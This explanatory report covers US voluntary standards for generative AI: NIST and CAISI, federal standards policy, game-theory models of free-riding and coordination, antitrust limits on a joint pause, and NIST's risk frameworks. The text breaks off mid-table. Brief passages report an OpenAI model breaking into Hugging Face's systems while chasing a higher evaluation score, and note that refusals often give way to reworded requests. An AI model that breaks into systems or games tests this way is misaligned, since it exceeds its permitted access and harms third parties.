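# Voluntary standards for building and testing generative AI: NIST's consortium, industry codes and why they depend on company adoption

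## What NIST does and what a voluntary standard is

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from very large collections of text, images or computer code and produces new material of the same kind. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known examples. Since 2022, companies and governments have called on the makers of these systems to agree on common ways of building them and testing them for danger. Much of the resulting work is voluntary, meaning that no law requires companies to follow it. In the United States, much of it has gone through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that can convene companies but cannot give them orders. NIST does not assume that a standard will work if nobody has to follow it, and a report it published in 2026 sketches a possible way to judge whether an AI standard meets its goals, including innovation, less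 harm and public trust.

In this report, a developer is a company that trains generative AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A safety evaluation tests what harm a model can do or help with and how well its safeguards work.

One such evaluation tests, before release, whether a model helps people carry out cyberattacks. A tester can give the model a program with a known flaw and see whether it writes working code to exploit the flaw. Or the tester can set two groups of people the same hacking task, let only one group use the model, and compare how far each gets. Specialists call the difference uplift, and in November 2026 NIST released a draft on measuring it, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, for public comment until 22 February 2027. The tester also has to attack the model's safeguards. *Managing Misuse Risk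 for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, warns that a model that declines a harmful request will often comply once somebody rewords it.

### A measurement agency without regulatory power

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and the agency took its present name in 1988. It is part of the Department of Commerce and works mainly on measurement. NIST lists atomic clocks, computer chips and electronic health records among the things that rely on its work. It does not regulate industries or enforce standards, as the engineering society IEEE explains in its guide *NIST*. It guides other federal agencies on standards but has no control over what they do, according to Standards Portal, the American National Standards Institute's site.

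So NIST cannot order a developer to run the cyberattack test, demand the results, or block the release of a model that proves capable of hacking. Carmakers work under a different arrangement. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and prescribes national safety standards, according to ABC News's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

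A small unit of NIST, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), tests AI models. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the second half of 2026. Most of its agreements and papers carry the CAISI name. The latest change follows the federal government's switch from "AI" to "super intelligence", or SI, which does not refer to a new kind of system. Some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate, as Terrill reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026).

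CAISI's job is to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and help industry write voluntary standards. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under which the unit evaluates their models before release. A developer that declines to sign such an agreement breaks no federal law. The unit's budget is $10 million a year, which ABC News put at about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

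### Why Washington relies on private standards

American policy is that private bodies should write most standards and that the government should use them. Congress put this policy into law in the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995. Under section 12(d), federal agencies must use technical standards that "voluntary consensus standards bodies" have developed or adopted. An agency may make an exception if using such a standard would be unlawful or impractical, but its head must then explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the agencies. NIST compiles the exceptions each year, most recently in its *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2025). Section 12(d) applies only to agencies and doesn't require companies to follow any standard.

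A group of companies counts as a consensus body only if its process meets the requirements in Circular A-119, OMB's (2016) instructions to agencies on applying the Act. The process must be open to interested parties, and no single interest may dominate it. Participants must have notice of meetings, time to review drafts and a fair way of settling conflicts, with an impartial appeal on procedure. The process must end in consensus, which OMB defines as general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. If four developers wrote a cyberattack test in private, they would fail the openness and balance requirements even if the test was good.

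NIST's own AI guidelines do not fully fit the definition either. The agency writes them and invites comments, but no outside body votes on them. They are closer to source material for a standard. NIST, the federal coordinator for AI standards, has also started a "Zero Drafts" pilot project to develop such standards faster and widen participation. Federal agencies can still use the guidelines in the meantime, because OMB lets them rely on other suitable documents, or write their own, where no suitable consensus standard exists. AI testing largely lacks such standards. When NIST released *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026, it described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

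OMB also wants agencies to prefer performance standards, which state a required result and leave the method open, over prescriptive standards, which fix the method. This preference is hard to apply to the cyberattack test. A performance standard might forbid a model from raising a novice's success rate at breaking into a network by more than a set amount. But that amount means little until testers agree on the network, the novices and the time allowed, which are all questions of method.

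OMB advises that agencies can ordinarily scrutinize standards for terms and measurement methods, whose content is mainly empirical, less closely than standards with less objective content. How to count successful break-ins is largely an empirical question, but a measurement agency has no special claim to decide how many should stop a release, because that is a judgement about acceptable risk.

### Best practice, standard, code, certification and regulation

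People use these words loosely, but the differences decide what anyone can hold a company to.

A best practice is a way of working that practitioners recommend, usually in general terms. In a 2025 draft, for example, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asked developers to measure the risk of misuse, including cyberattacks, and to reduce it before deployment. It counted only the risk that a model adds to what attackers can already do with other tools. It set seven objectives and left organisations to meet them "in a manner they deem appropriate". Developers following this advice could do very different amounts of testing, from a month of work by professional hackers to an afternoon of automated quizzes.

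A voluntary standard is a published specification that no law obliges a company to follow. It is more precise than a best practice. A standard for the cyberattack test would specify the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the scoring, so that two laboratories testing the same model would get similar results and an outsider could tell whether a developer had complied.

Publication also matters, and the White House announced a recent set of voluntary tests without it. Cameron reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance on the tech* (2026) that President Trump issued an order in June 2026 asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. On 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, a White House official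 said that voluntary tests of models' hacking ability were final. Rozen reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) that the official did not immediately explain the metrics or how the government would report results. The text was still not public in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

A developer can take part in such a programme, but nobody outside it can apply the test or criticise it, so it is a voluntary test and not yet a voluntary standard. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system, which is a fair warning that developers can have little real choice when the government asks them to take part.

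A code of practice is a written set of commitments that companies sign, with or without a law behind it. It might include a promise to test every frontier model for help with cyberattacks before release, without specifying how to test. The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is a code in this sense. Unlike a standard, a code comes with a list of companies that have committed to it. However, OMB excludes "institutional codes of ethics" from its definition of a standard, so a code that contained only principles would not benefit from the 1995 Act.

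Certification is a formal statement, normally from an outside body, that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. OMB classes it as one kind of conformity assessment, the general term for demonstrating that something meets its requirements. A supplier's declaration is a weaker kind, in which the developer vouches for itself. In accreditation, another body checks that the certifier is competent. For the cyberattack test, an independent laboratory might inspect the developer's work and certify that it followed the standard. This requires a standard with specific requirements, because advice to do what a company deems appropriate is too vague to certify against usefully.

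A regulation is a rule with the force of law, so the developer would have to run the test, and perhaps reach a certain result, or face a penalty.

Until a law requires companies to follow a standard, its effect depends on buy-in, which means that companies use the standard in their own work, not just that they join the body that wrote it or sign a pledge. In the example, buy-in means that engineers run the test on each new model and that a bad result can delay the launch. Buy-in is much harder for outsiders to see than signatures are, because the evidence for it is in a company's internal records.

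### How a voluntary text acquires force

A voluntary standard can still put pressure on companies, most directly through purchasing. A buyer writes the standard into a contract, and a seller who wants the contract has to meet it. OMB counts procurement among the ways agencies "use" a standard, and the first arrangements for AI are in place. NIST announced that CAISI had signed a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government. The agreement is meant to support evaluation at the point of purchase for USAi, a platform that offers AI tools to federal staff. If the cyberattack test became a condition of sale there, a developer could still refuse it but would lose the customer. This pressure applies only to companies that want the business and to the models they offer for sale, so it would not reach a more powerful model that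 a developer keeps for its own use.

A legislature or regulator can also refer to an existing standard instead of drafting its own rule. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference, and it can make a voluntary standard mandatory. A law can also give some legal protection to companies that follow a standard without requiring them to follow it, as some state AI laws do with NIST's risk management framework.

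Standards go out of date, however, and OMB tells agencies to keep the versions in their regulations current. This is hard to do for AI, because a hacking task that this year's models fail may be easy for next year's. Access can also be a problem, because private bodies often hold the copyright in their standards, while federal law requires agencies to make any standard they incorporate reasonably available to the people it affects.

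Courts can also give a voluntary standard legal weight, though more slowly. In a negligence case, the judge or jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care. A published standard is evidence of what careful companies do, but whether the defendant followed it does not settle the case. The classic American example is *The T.J. Hooper*, decided by a federal appeals court in 1932. Barges had sunk in a storm, and the tugs towing them had no working radios to pick up the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner liable because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a reasonable precaution.

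The victim of a cyberattack might argue that a developer skipped a test that published guidance recommended. A developer that had run the test would cite the same guidance in its defence. American courts have largely not settled how to treat such arguments about AI models, and the plaintiff would also have to address the fact that a criminal, rather than the developer, carried out the attack.

Insurers can act before a lawsuit because they choose whom to cover and at what price. Cyber insurers commonly ask applicants about precautions such as multi-factor login. An insurer could similarly ask a developer for its cyberattack test results. To set a premium, however, the insurer would want to know how much the test reduces expected losses, and there is little claims history to estimate that from.

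Finally, certification lets people demand compliance even if they can't judge it themselves. A hospital buying a chatbot can't test how good the chatbot is at hacking, but it can ask for a certificate. Companies can already seek certification against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. That standard covers the management system, not the behaviour of a given model, so a developer could hold the certificate and still release a model that is very good at breaking into networks. A certificate is of little use to buyers unless they know what it covers.

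All of these routes work better when the text is precise. For example, a contracting officer can check whether a developer ran a named set of tasks, but can hardly check a promise to test responsibly.

Supporters of common practices for AI disagree about who should set them. Some want a government agency to work towards consensus with companies, researchers and other interested parties, as NIST does through its AI Consortium. Others would give the job to an industry body with real power over its members. A third group wants binding law and sees voluntary codes as a stopgap.

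## Why a voluntary standard depends on the companies that adopt it

Each AI developer decides whether to use a voluntary standard, whoever writes it, and may have good commercial reasons not to. Testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks takes staff and computing time, and may cause weeks of delay. Much of the benefit goes to others, such as the potential victims of an attack and the rival companies that would share the blame for one.

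### What companies supply

The authors of a standard want technical knowledge, adoption and legitimacy from companies, and they can get one of these without the others.

Developers know how their models behave, what a test costs and which safeguards fail in practice. Héritier and Eckert observed in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (2008) that governments increasingly rely on private actors in technically complex areas because those actors have more expertise. But a company can lend engineers to a working group and never run the test that the group designs. A government can also get some of this knowledge by hiring people from the laboratories or testing models itself, as NIST does.

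Adoption, or buy-in, is what lowers the risk. A law can compel it, whereas a voluntary standard has to attract it.

A standard has legitimacy when people believe that it is a fair measure and that companies ought to follow it. More company involvement in writing a test can increase its legitimacy within the industry, because other developers can see that it is workable, but reduce its legitimacy with the public, who may suspect that the companies have gone easy on themselves. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), gave heavy input from multinational corporations as one reason for scepticism about ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management.

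### Free-riding

Suppose ten developers could each adopt the same cyberattack test at a cost of 4. The numbers here are illustrative. Each adoption adds 1 to every developer's payoff, including the adopter's, because fewer attacks mean fewer lawsuits and less public anger at the industry. If all ten adopt, each receives 10 and pays 4, for a net payoff of 6, compared with 0 if none adopt.

All ten developers prefer universal adoption to universal refusal, but each decides only for itself. Adopting costs a developer 4 and brings it 1, so its own payoff falls by 3 however many rivals adopt. If all nine rivals adopt, for example, a developer gets 6 by adopting and 9 by refusing. If every developer cares only about its own payoff, all ten refuse and get 0, even though each adoption would have raised their combined payoff by 6.

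A developer free-rides when it benefits from others' compliance without complying itself. Promises do little to stop this, because a developer that fully believes its nine rivals' promises still gains 3 by breaking its own.

A penalty of more than 3 for refusing would change the decision. With a penalty of 3.5, a developer whose rivals all adopt gets 5.5 by refusing and 6 by adopting. The penalty must be larger if refusal is hard to detect, and must exceed 12 if outsiders catch only one refusal in four. A benefit worth more than 3 that only adopters receive, such as access to government contracts, would work as well as a certain penalty.

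Partial agreements are possible but unfair. If five developers could bind one another to adopt the standard, each of them would gain 1, while the five outside the agreement would each gain 5 without adopting it. This is one reason it matters that some companies stayed out of the White House accord.

Group size also matters. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) drew on the economist Mancur Olson's theory that large groups need sanctions to overcome free-riding, while in small groups one or two members may value the common good enough to contribute more than their share. Its example was DuPont, which suffered so much of the harm from the chemical industry's bad reputation that it had reason to act whatever smaller firms did. In the illustration, a developer that gained 5 from its own adoption, instead of 1, would adopt alone. Frontier AI has only a handful of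 leading developers, which is encouraging if Olson's theory holds. However, a large developer that tests its own models does not make its rivals' models safer.

### Coordination

Adopting a standard is sometimes profitable, but only if enough rivals adopt it too. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that companies ignore the public benefit when deciding whether to adopt the standard. Each adopter gains 3 from contracts and cheaper insurance and pays 1 for testing. It also loses 0.5 for each of its nine rivals that stays out, because those rivals release their models sooner and take some of its customers. A developer that refuses gets 0.

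An adopter's payoff is then 2 minus half the number of rivals that stay out. An adopter makes money if fewer than four rivals stay out, breaks even at four and loses money if more than four do. If everyone adopts, each developer gets 2 and none wants to leave. If nobody has adopted, the first developer to do so would get -2.5, so none does. Both outcomes are stable, although all ten developers prefer the one in which everyone adopts.

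| Rivals that adopt | Free-riding: adopt | Free-riding: refuse | Coordination: adopt | Coordination: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -3 | 0 | -2.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 0 |

A small penalty or added benefit does more here than it does against free-riding. With a penalty of 1 for refusing, a developer still gains by adopting when as many as five rivals stay outside, up from three. Raising the members-only benefit from 3 to 4 has the same effect. The penalty or the extra benefit has to exceed 2.5 for a developer to gain by adopting alone. Either measure can also be temporary, because once most developers have adopted, the contracts and insurance are enough to keep them in. In the free-riding case, developers would stop testing as soon as the penalty ended.

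A developer's decision also depends on what it expects its rivals to do. If it assigns every rival the same probability of adopting, it gains from adopting once that probability exceeds five in nine, or about 56%. A believable public commitment by several large companies might raise expectations above that threshold. An agency such as NIST can bring companies together but cannot punish them, so it has a real chance of solving a coordination problem but little chance of solving free-riding.

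### Which problem AI developers face

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, applied this kind of reasoning to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). In their model, a company cooperates if it keeps its investment in safety at an acceptable level, and defects if it cuts that investment to move faster. Companies that cooperate still compete on everything else.

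With two companies, let *p* be the probability that the other one cooperates. Cooperating is rational when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

where *a* is the payoff if both cooperate, *b* the payoff from cooperating while the other defects, *c* the payoff from defecting while the other cooperates, and *d* the payoff if both defect. From this the authors derived five things that favour cooperation: more trust (a higher *p*), a larger shared gain (*a*), a smaller loss from being let down (a higher *b*), less to gain from cheating (a lower *c*) and a worse outcome when everybody cheats (a lower *d*).

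The free-riding example has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The coordination example resembles a Stag Hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Askell and colleagues noted that any change that solves the Prisoner's Dilemma also solves the Stag Hunt, but the reverse is not always true.

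Askell and colleagues expected the ordinary incentives for safety to be weak in AI, because customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is and much of the harm falls on people who never bought it. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, but regulation, liability and customers have raised the minimum level of safety in their industry. Askell and colleagues' argument assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, though they acknowledged that later entrants often do better.

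Companies that deal with each other repeatedly have more reason to cooperate, since they can retaliate against a rival that cheats. This can make a Prisoner's Dilemma more like a Stag Hunt. But companies can only retaliate against cheating they detect, and skipped tests are hard to detect from outside. Companies also have little reason to worry about later retaliation if progress is so fast that a single lead could settle the competition.

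By the summer of 2026, journalists were also describing the AI labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) appeared after an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had made the company pause its training, and that developers might have to pace their progress to give society time to adapt.

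The prisoner's dilemma describes a slowdown well, because each company gives up months of progress and gains most if only the others slow down. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called for a six-month pause in training and collected tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory paused. Companies would give up less by adopting a shared cyberattack test. If the test takes a few days and helps to win contracts, it is probably closer to the coordination case, and agreement should be easier to reach. If a bad result obliges a developer to hold back its best model for months, companies again have a reason to free-ride.

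### Standards as clubs

Companies sometimes adopt costly standards that no law requires. Potoski and Prakash explained this by treating voluntary programmes as clubs. Members pay to produce a public benefit, such as cleaner air, and in return get benefits that outsiders do not, mainly the right to use the programme's good name. One member's use of the name does not prevent others from using it.

A company could clean up its factory without joining a voluntary program, but membership makes the effort visible and believable to outsiders. ISO 14001 requires a facility to review its environmental practices, carry out a plan for managing them, assign responsibility and have a way of correcting problems. Setting up and externally auditing such a system cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. Even so, nearly 50,000 facilities in about 118 countries were certified by 2003. Ford required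 its suppliers to get the certificate, and one plant flew an ISO 14001 flag. Potoski and Prakash found that certified American facilities complied better with environmental law than they would have without certification.

The theory implies that a standard for AI needs to offer a reward that companies refusing to adopt it cannot share. Many of the benefits trade associations provide are not exclusive in this way. Jennifer Nash pointed out in a chapter on environmental codes that companies can benefit from an association's lobbying without joining it.

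A standard can also lose some of its appeal as it succeeds, because membership no longer distinguishes a company once all its competitors belong. *Green Clubs*, an economic model published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, treats this crowding and free-riding as opposing pressures, because the public gains from more members while each new member makes the badge less special. If a federal agency buys only from developers that pass a test, however, the certificate is still worth having even if every developer holds it, because a developer that lost it would lose the sale. Access to customers is therefore a better reward than prestige for AI, where the aim is for every frontier developer to test its models.

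### Poor performers and adoption on paper

A voluntary programme's good reputation also attracts companies that don't deserve it. King and Lenox described two ways this can ruin a programme. If the programme can't keep out poor performers, they may join to disguise their record, which economists call adverse selection. If it can't observe what members do, they may adopt the standard on paper and skip the work, which is called moral hazard. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, treated both as separate challenges from free-riding, in which a company can stay outside the programme and still benefit from it.

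In the coordination example, when all ten developers have joined, a member that runs the test gets 2. A member that skips it saves the cost of 1, keeps the contracts and gets 3. If an auditor takes the contracts away from members caught skipping the test, members do better by running it only when the chance of being caught is above one in three.

King and Lenox argued that a shared standard can make matters worse by acting as a "smoke screen". When companies respond to public pressure in their own ways, outsiders learn something from the differences, which a shared standard hides. Courts may also give legal weight to a voluntary standard, so companies have a reason to adopt one on paper: after an accident, they can cite their membership as evidence that they followed accepted practice.

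Some scholars think voluntary programmes can control their members without formal punishment, through embarrassment, new professional norms and the spread of useful methods. King and Lenox tested this view on the chemical industry, and their results counted against it. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, lists what King thinks effective programmes share: pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial compliance checks, often by third parties, and a forum for revising the rules. An AI pledge with no outside check has little protection against bad members.

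### The threat of law

Political scientists say self-regulation works "in the shadow of hierarchy" when companies expect the government to legislate if they do nothing. The threat gives an industry a common reason to act. But because a law usually applies to everyone, a single company may still prefer to let its rivals do the work of preventing it.

Suppose that, in the free-riding example, Congress will pass a law that costs each developer 5 unless all ten adopt the test. If the other nine adopt, a developer now gets 6 by adopting and 4 by refusing. But if no others adopt, it gets -8 by adopting, because it cannot prevent the law alone, and -5 by refusing. Universal adoption and universal refusal are therefore both stable, so the threat has turned free-riding into a coordination problem. If eight adopters were enough to prevent the law, two developers could refuse and rely on the others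 to prevent it.

A threat aimed only at holdouts is more effective, because it works like the penalty in the original example. A legislature could, for instance, adopt a stricter rule but exempt companies that pass an independent audit. Either kind of threat loses force if companies expect Congress to do nothing.

### Whether companies join only if the text is weak

Critics often object that voluntary standards attract companies by requiring very little of them. In *Government Clubs* (2008), a study of environmental programmes run by the US government, Coglianese and Nash saw a tension in all clubs between attracting members and upholding standards. The public benefit depends on both how many companies join and what the programme requires of them.

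A milder standard sometimes reduces more risk than a strict one because more companies adopt it. Suppose a strict cyberattack test would remove 3 units of risk at each developer that adopts it, but only three of ten developers would. It would remove 9 units in total, while a milder test that removes 1 unit at each developer and is adopted by all ten would remove 10. But a standard that only describes what all ten already do removes no risk. And if one careless developer accounts for most of the risk, whether that developer adopts the standard matters most.

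The chemical industry's code, Responsible Care, partly supports the objection. It contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets. King and Lenox noted that a company could use less paper in its offices and so meet the requirement to keep reducing waste. Similarly, an AI developer could run a few minor tests and say it had kept a promise to test its models "appropriately".

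ISO 14001, however, attracted tens of thousands of facilities despite its cost. But it certifies a management system rather than a level of pollution, and companies with poor records could join. Its success shows that companies will pay for a valuable certificate, but not that they would accept a demanding limit on what they produce.

The objection is therefore strongest when a standard offers companies only good publicity. Companies may accept a stricter standard if adopting it helps them win contracts or get insurance. A standard can also set a strict test method without specifying which result should stop a release. That is a real concession, but if developers publish precise, comparable results, buyers, insurers and legislators can at least set their own limits.

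### What antitrust law allows rivals to agree on

Developers could try to solve free-riding themselves by agreeing to punish any company that refuses to test, but American antitrust law limits such agreements. King and Lenox cited antitrust law as one reason the chemical association had little control over its members.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering the justification.

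Courts would normally judge a joint test method under the rule of reason. It specifies how to measure a model's hacking ability and leaves each developer free to decide what to sell, when and at what price. It may also help competition by letting buyers compare products. But a joint standard can still create antitrust liability. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld the liability of steel conduit makers that had packed a standards meeting to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code. Large AI developers would run a similar risk if they designed a test that only large developers could afford. They can reduce that risk by using an open process with balanced voting and by keeping prices and release dates out of the discussion.

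A joint delay carries more legal risk because it is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop supplying new products. If a court treated it as a limit on output, the companies could not defend it by showing that it made people safer. Safety is a weak defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous engineering, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as contrary to the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thought a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause in frontier AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on outsiders, but a company's lawyers can't count on that.

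The legal risk increases with the strength of the commitment. A developer that pauses on its own faces little risk because it has made no agreement. If each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can order pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend, although one company's failed test can still stop another's work. A formal pact carries the most risk because the commitments, notifications, checks and penalties that would make a pause effective would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

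On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies, arguing that a slowdown would reduce the value of the subscriptions they pay for, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Public statements of support fall short of a binding agreement, but even a doubtful antitrust claim makes lawyers cautious because a company that loses can owe three times the damages.

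This caution already affects safety work. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, but only ones already released. An article in Lawfare suggested that fear of regulators might be the reason. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that developers also share information about Chinese companies that copy their models' abilities by collecting the outputs. They share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. The forum's director testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter the copying, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). That article is not neutral, because it was written by people who had drafted an earlier proposal for legal protection, but it acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may also keep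 the companies from cooperating.

Companies can ask in advance whether a joint plan raises antitrust concerns. The Justice Department issues business review letters, which state whether it intends to challenge a plan, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives advisory opinions. Both can take months, and neither prevents a private lawsuit. In late 2024, the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Still, the lawyer Evan Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. A slow review matters less for a test method that companies will use for years than for an urgent response to a new danger.

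Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, but Altman said companies do not need to wait for one. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would go further and protect good-faith cooperation on listed security risks, including coordinated delays. Companies would have to prove they acted only to address those risks and notify the Justice Department before any delay. Senators also tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, as Gold reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

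FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* (2026). Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that shut out competitors.

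Companies probably need only guidance to agree on a common cyberattack test, since antitrust law already leaves room for joint standards. A binding agreement to delay together would need firmer legal protection. NIST cannot provide that protection by hosting the meeting, because an agency's presence does not by itself exempt companies from antitrust law. If Congress ordered developers to stop at a specified level of danger, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, since they would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement with their rivals.

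## The case for consensus convened by a government agency

Some developers of generative AI were asking for common practices before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) contained a joint recommendation from OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to such models. The companies urged other providers to publish rules against harmful uses such as spam and fraud, and to enforce them, for example by filtering content or approving applications before granting access. They also wanted providers to evaluate their models comprehensively, document known weaknesses and disclose what they learned about misuse. The three companies expected this advice to change significantly because commercial use of language models was new.

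Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sent statements of support, but none promised to follow the recommendations. Such a promise would have been hard to check, since the text did not specify what a comprehensive evaluation involved. Percy Liang, who directed a Stanford research centre on these models, welcomed the statement as a first step and asked for more voices from academia, industry and civil society. He added that "the legitimacy of the process" mattered as well as the result.

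Three companies can't easily give standards legitimacy on their own, because rivals may suspect them of writing rules that suit their products. Supporters of NIST's approach think a public agency can, because it invites everyone to take part and doesn't sell models.

### What supporters expect from an agency

NIST, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for large technology companies, all make versions of this case.

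One argument for having a government agency convene the work is that the knowledge needed for good safety tests is spread across organisations. In comments to NIST, ITI (2024) distinguished developers from deployers, the companies that put a model to a particular use. A developer knows how it chose the training data and what tests it ran, while a hospital that deploys the model knows which doctors will use it and for what. Neither can write a good safety test alone, and NIST needs both because it knows about measurement but trains no frontier models. NIST describes its information technology laboratory as a "neutral convener" of organisations with different views.

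Supporters also argue that guidance can change faster than law. NIST wrote the first version of its main AI framework in 18 months, while the European Union took more than three years to bring its AI Act from proposal into force. ITI worried that even guidance could become outdated. When NIST was preparing advice on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, ITI asked it not to "prematurely lock organizations into one set of practices". In *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, written for the Chamber, Richards (2025) argued that voluntary standards leave room for rapid technical change and still provide accountability.

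The third claim is that companies adopt what they helped to write, because they know the text is workable and some of their staff already understand it. In February 2024, ITI reported that its members were using NIST's year-old framework, and praised the freedom it gave them to choose their own practices. This is a trade association's account of its own members. The companies that helped with the drafting may also have been the ones that already took risk management seriously, in which case taking part did not cause them to adopt the framework.

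### How NIST wrote the AI Risk Management Framework

Congress directed NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. According to NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021), the agency asked the public for information in July 2021, held a workshop that October and published a concept paper in December. It released a first draft in March 2022 and a second later that year, held a workshop on each, and published the final text on 26 January 2023. During this process, NIST received about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations.

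Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, said at the launch event that the process had been "consensus driven, open, and transparent", according to MeriTalk. The process was open, but it did not produce consensus as OMB defines it, because NIST's staff decided which comments to accept.

The framework first describes how to think about AI risks and what makes a system trustworthy. It then sorts the work into four functions: *govern* (assign responsibility and set policy), *map* (work out where people will use a system and what could go wrong), *measure* (test for those problems) and *manage* (decide what to do about them). For the cyberattack test, a developer would name the person who can stop a release, identify likely attackers, run the test, and then add safeguards or delay the model. NIST left the developer to decide what result would justify a delay. It also published a *Playbook* of suggestions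 for applying the framework.

### The Generative AI Profile

ChatGPT appeared two months before the framework did, and in October 2023 President Biden ordered NIST to write a companion to it for generative AI. NIST took advice from a public working group that met online and, according to CIO Dive, had 2,500 members. The group concentrated on governance, testing before release, disclosing incidents, and tracing where content came from. NIST's April 2024 draft offered developers 400 ways to manage risks, and the final version, published that July, has roughly half as many.

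That document, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), has the same main title as the framework, but most people know it as the Generative AI Profile. A profile applies the general framework to one technology or setting. This one lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- false statements that a model presents with confidence
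- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- loss of privacy
- environmental damage
- harmful bias and excessive uniformity
- unhealthy relationships between people and AI systems, including over-reliance
- misinformation and disinformation
- weaker computer security
- infringement of intellectual property
- obscene or abusive images
- poorly vetted data and components from other suppliers

In 2024, NIST listed only risks with some empirical evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. This kept the list credible to companies, but the list soon became dated. None of its twelve risks squarely covers a model that breaks into another company's systems without being told to, as an OpenAI model did to Hugging Face in 2026. The discussion of biological weapons relies on studies that found models gave little more help than a search engine, and developers have released several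 generations of models since. NIST can correct such passages without waiting for Congress, which its supporters cite as an advantage, but that advantage depends on NIST continuing to make the updates.

Confabulation (more commonly called "hallucination"), the second risk on NIST's list, shows how the Profile gets from a danger to a set of actions. A language model generates text by predicting which word is likely to come next, and a likely sentence can be false. It can also come with an invented source or plausible but faulty reasoning. NIST gives the example of a model that summarises patients' records incorrectly, leading a doctor to make the wrong diagnosis.

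NIST labels each suggested action with the risks it addresses. The table applies five of the actions for confabulation to a tool like the one in NIST's example. The middle and right-hand columns are illustrative.

| Suggested action | What the developer might do | What the developer must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Govern: set minimum performance thresholds for approving a release | Hold the tool back if too many summaries contain an error | How many errors are too many |
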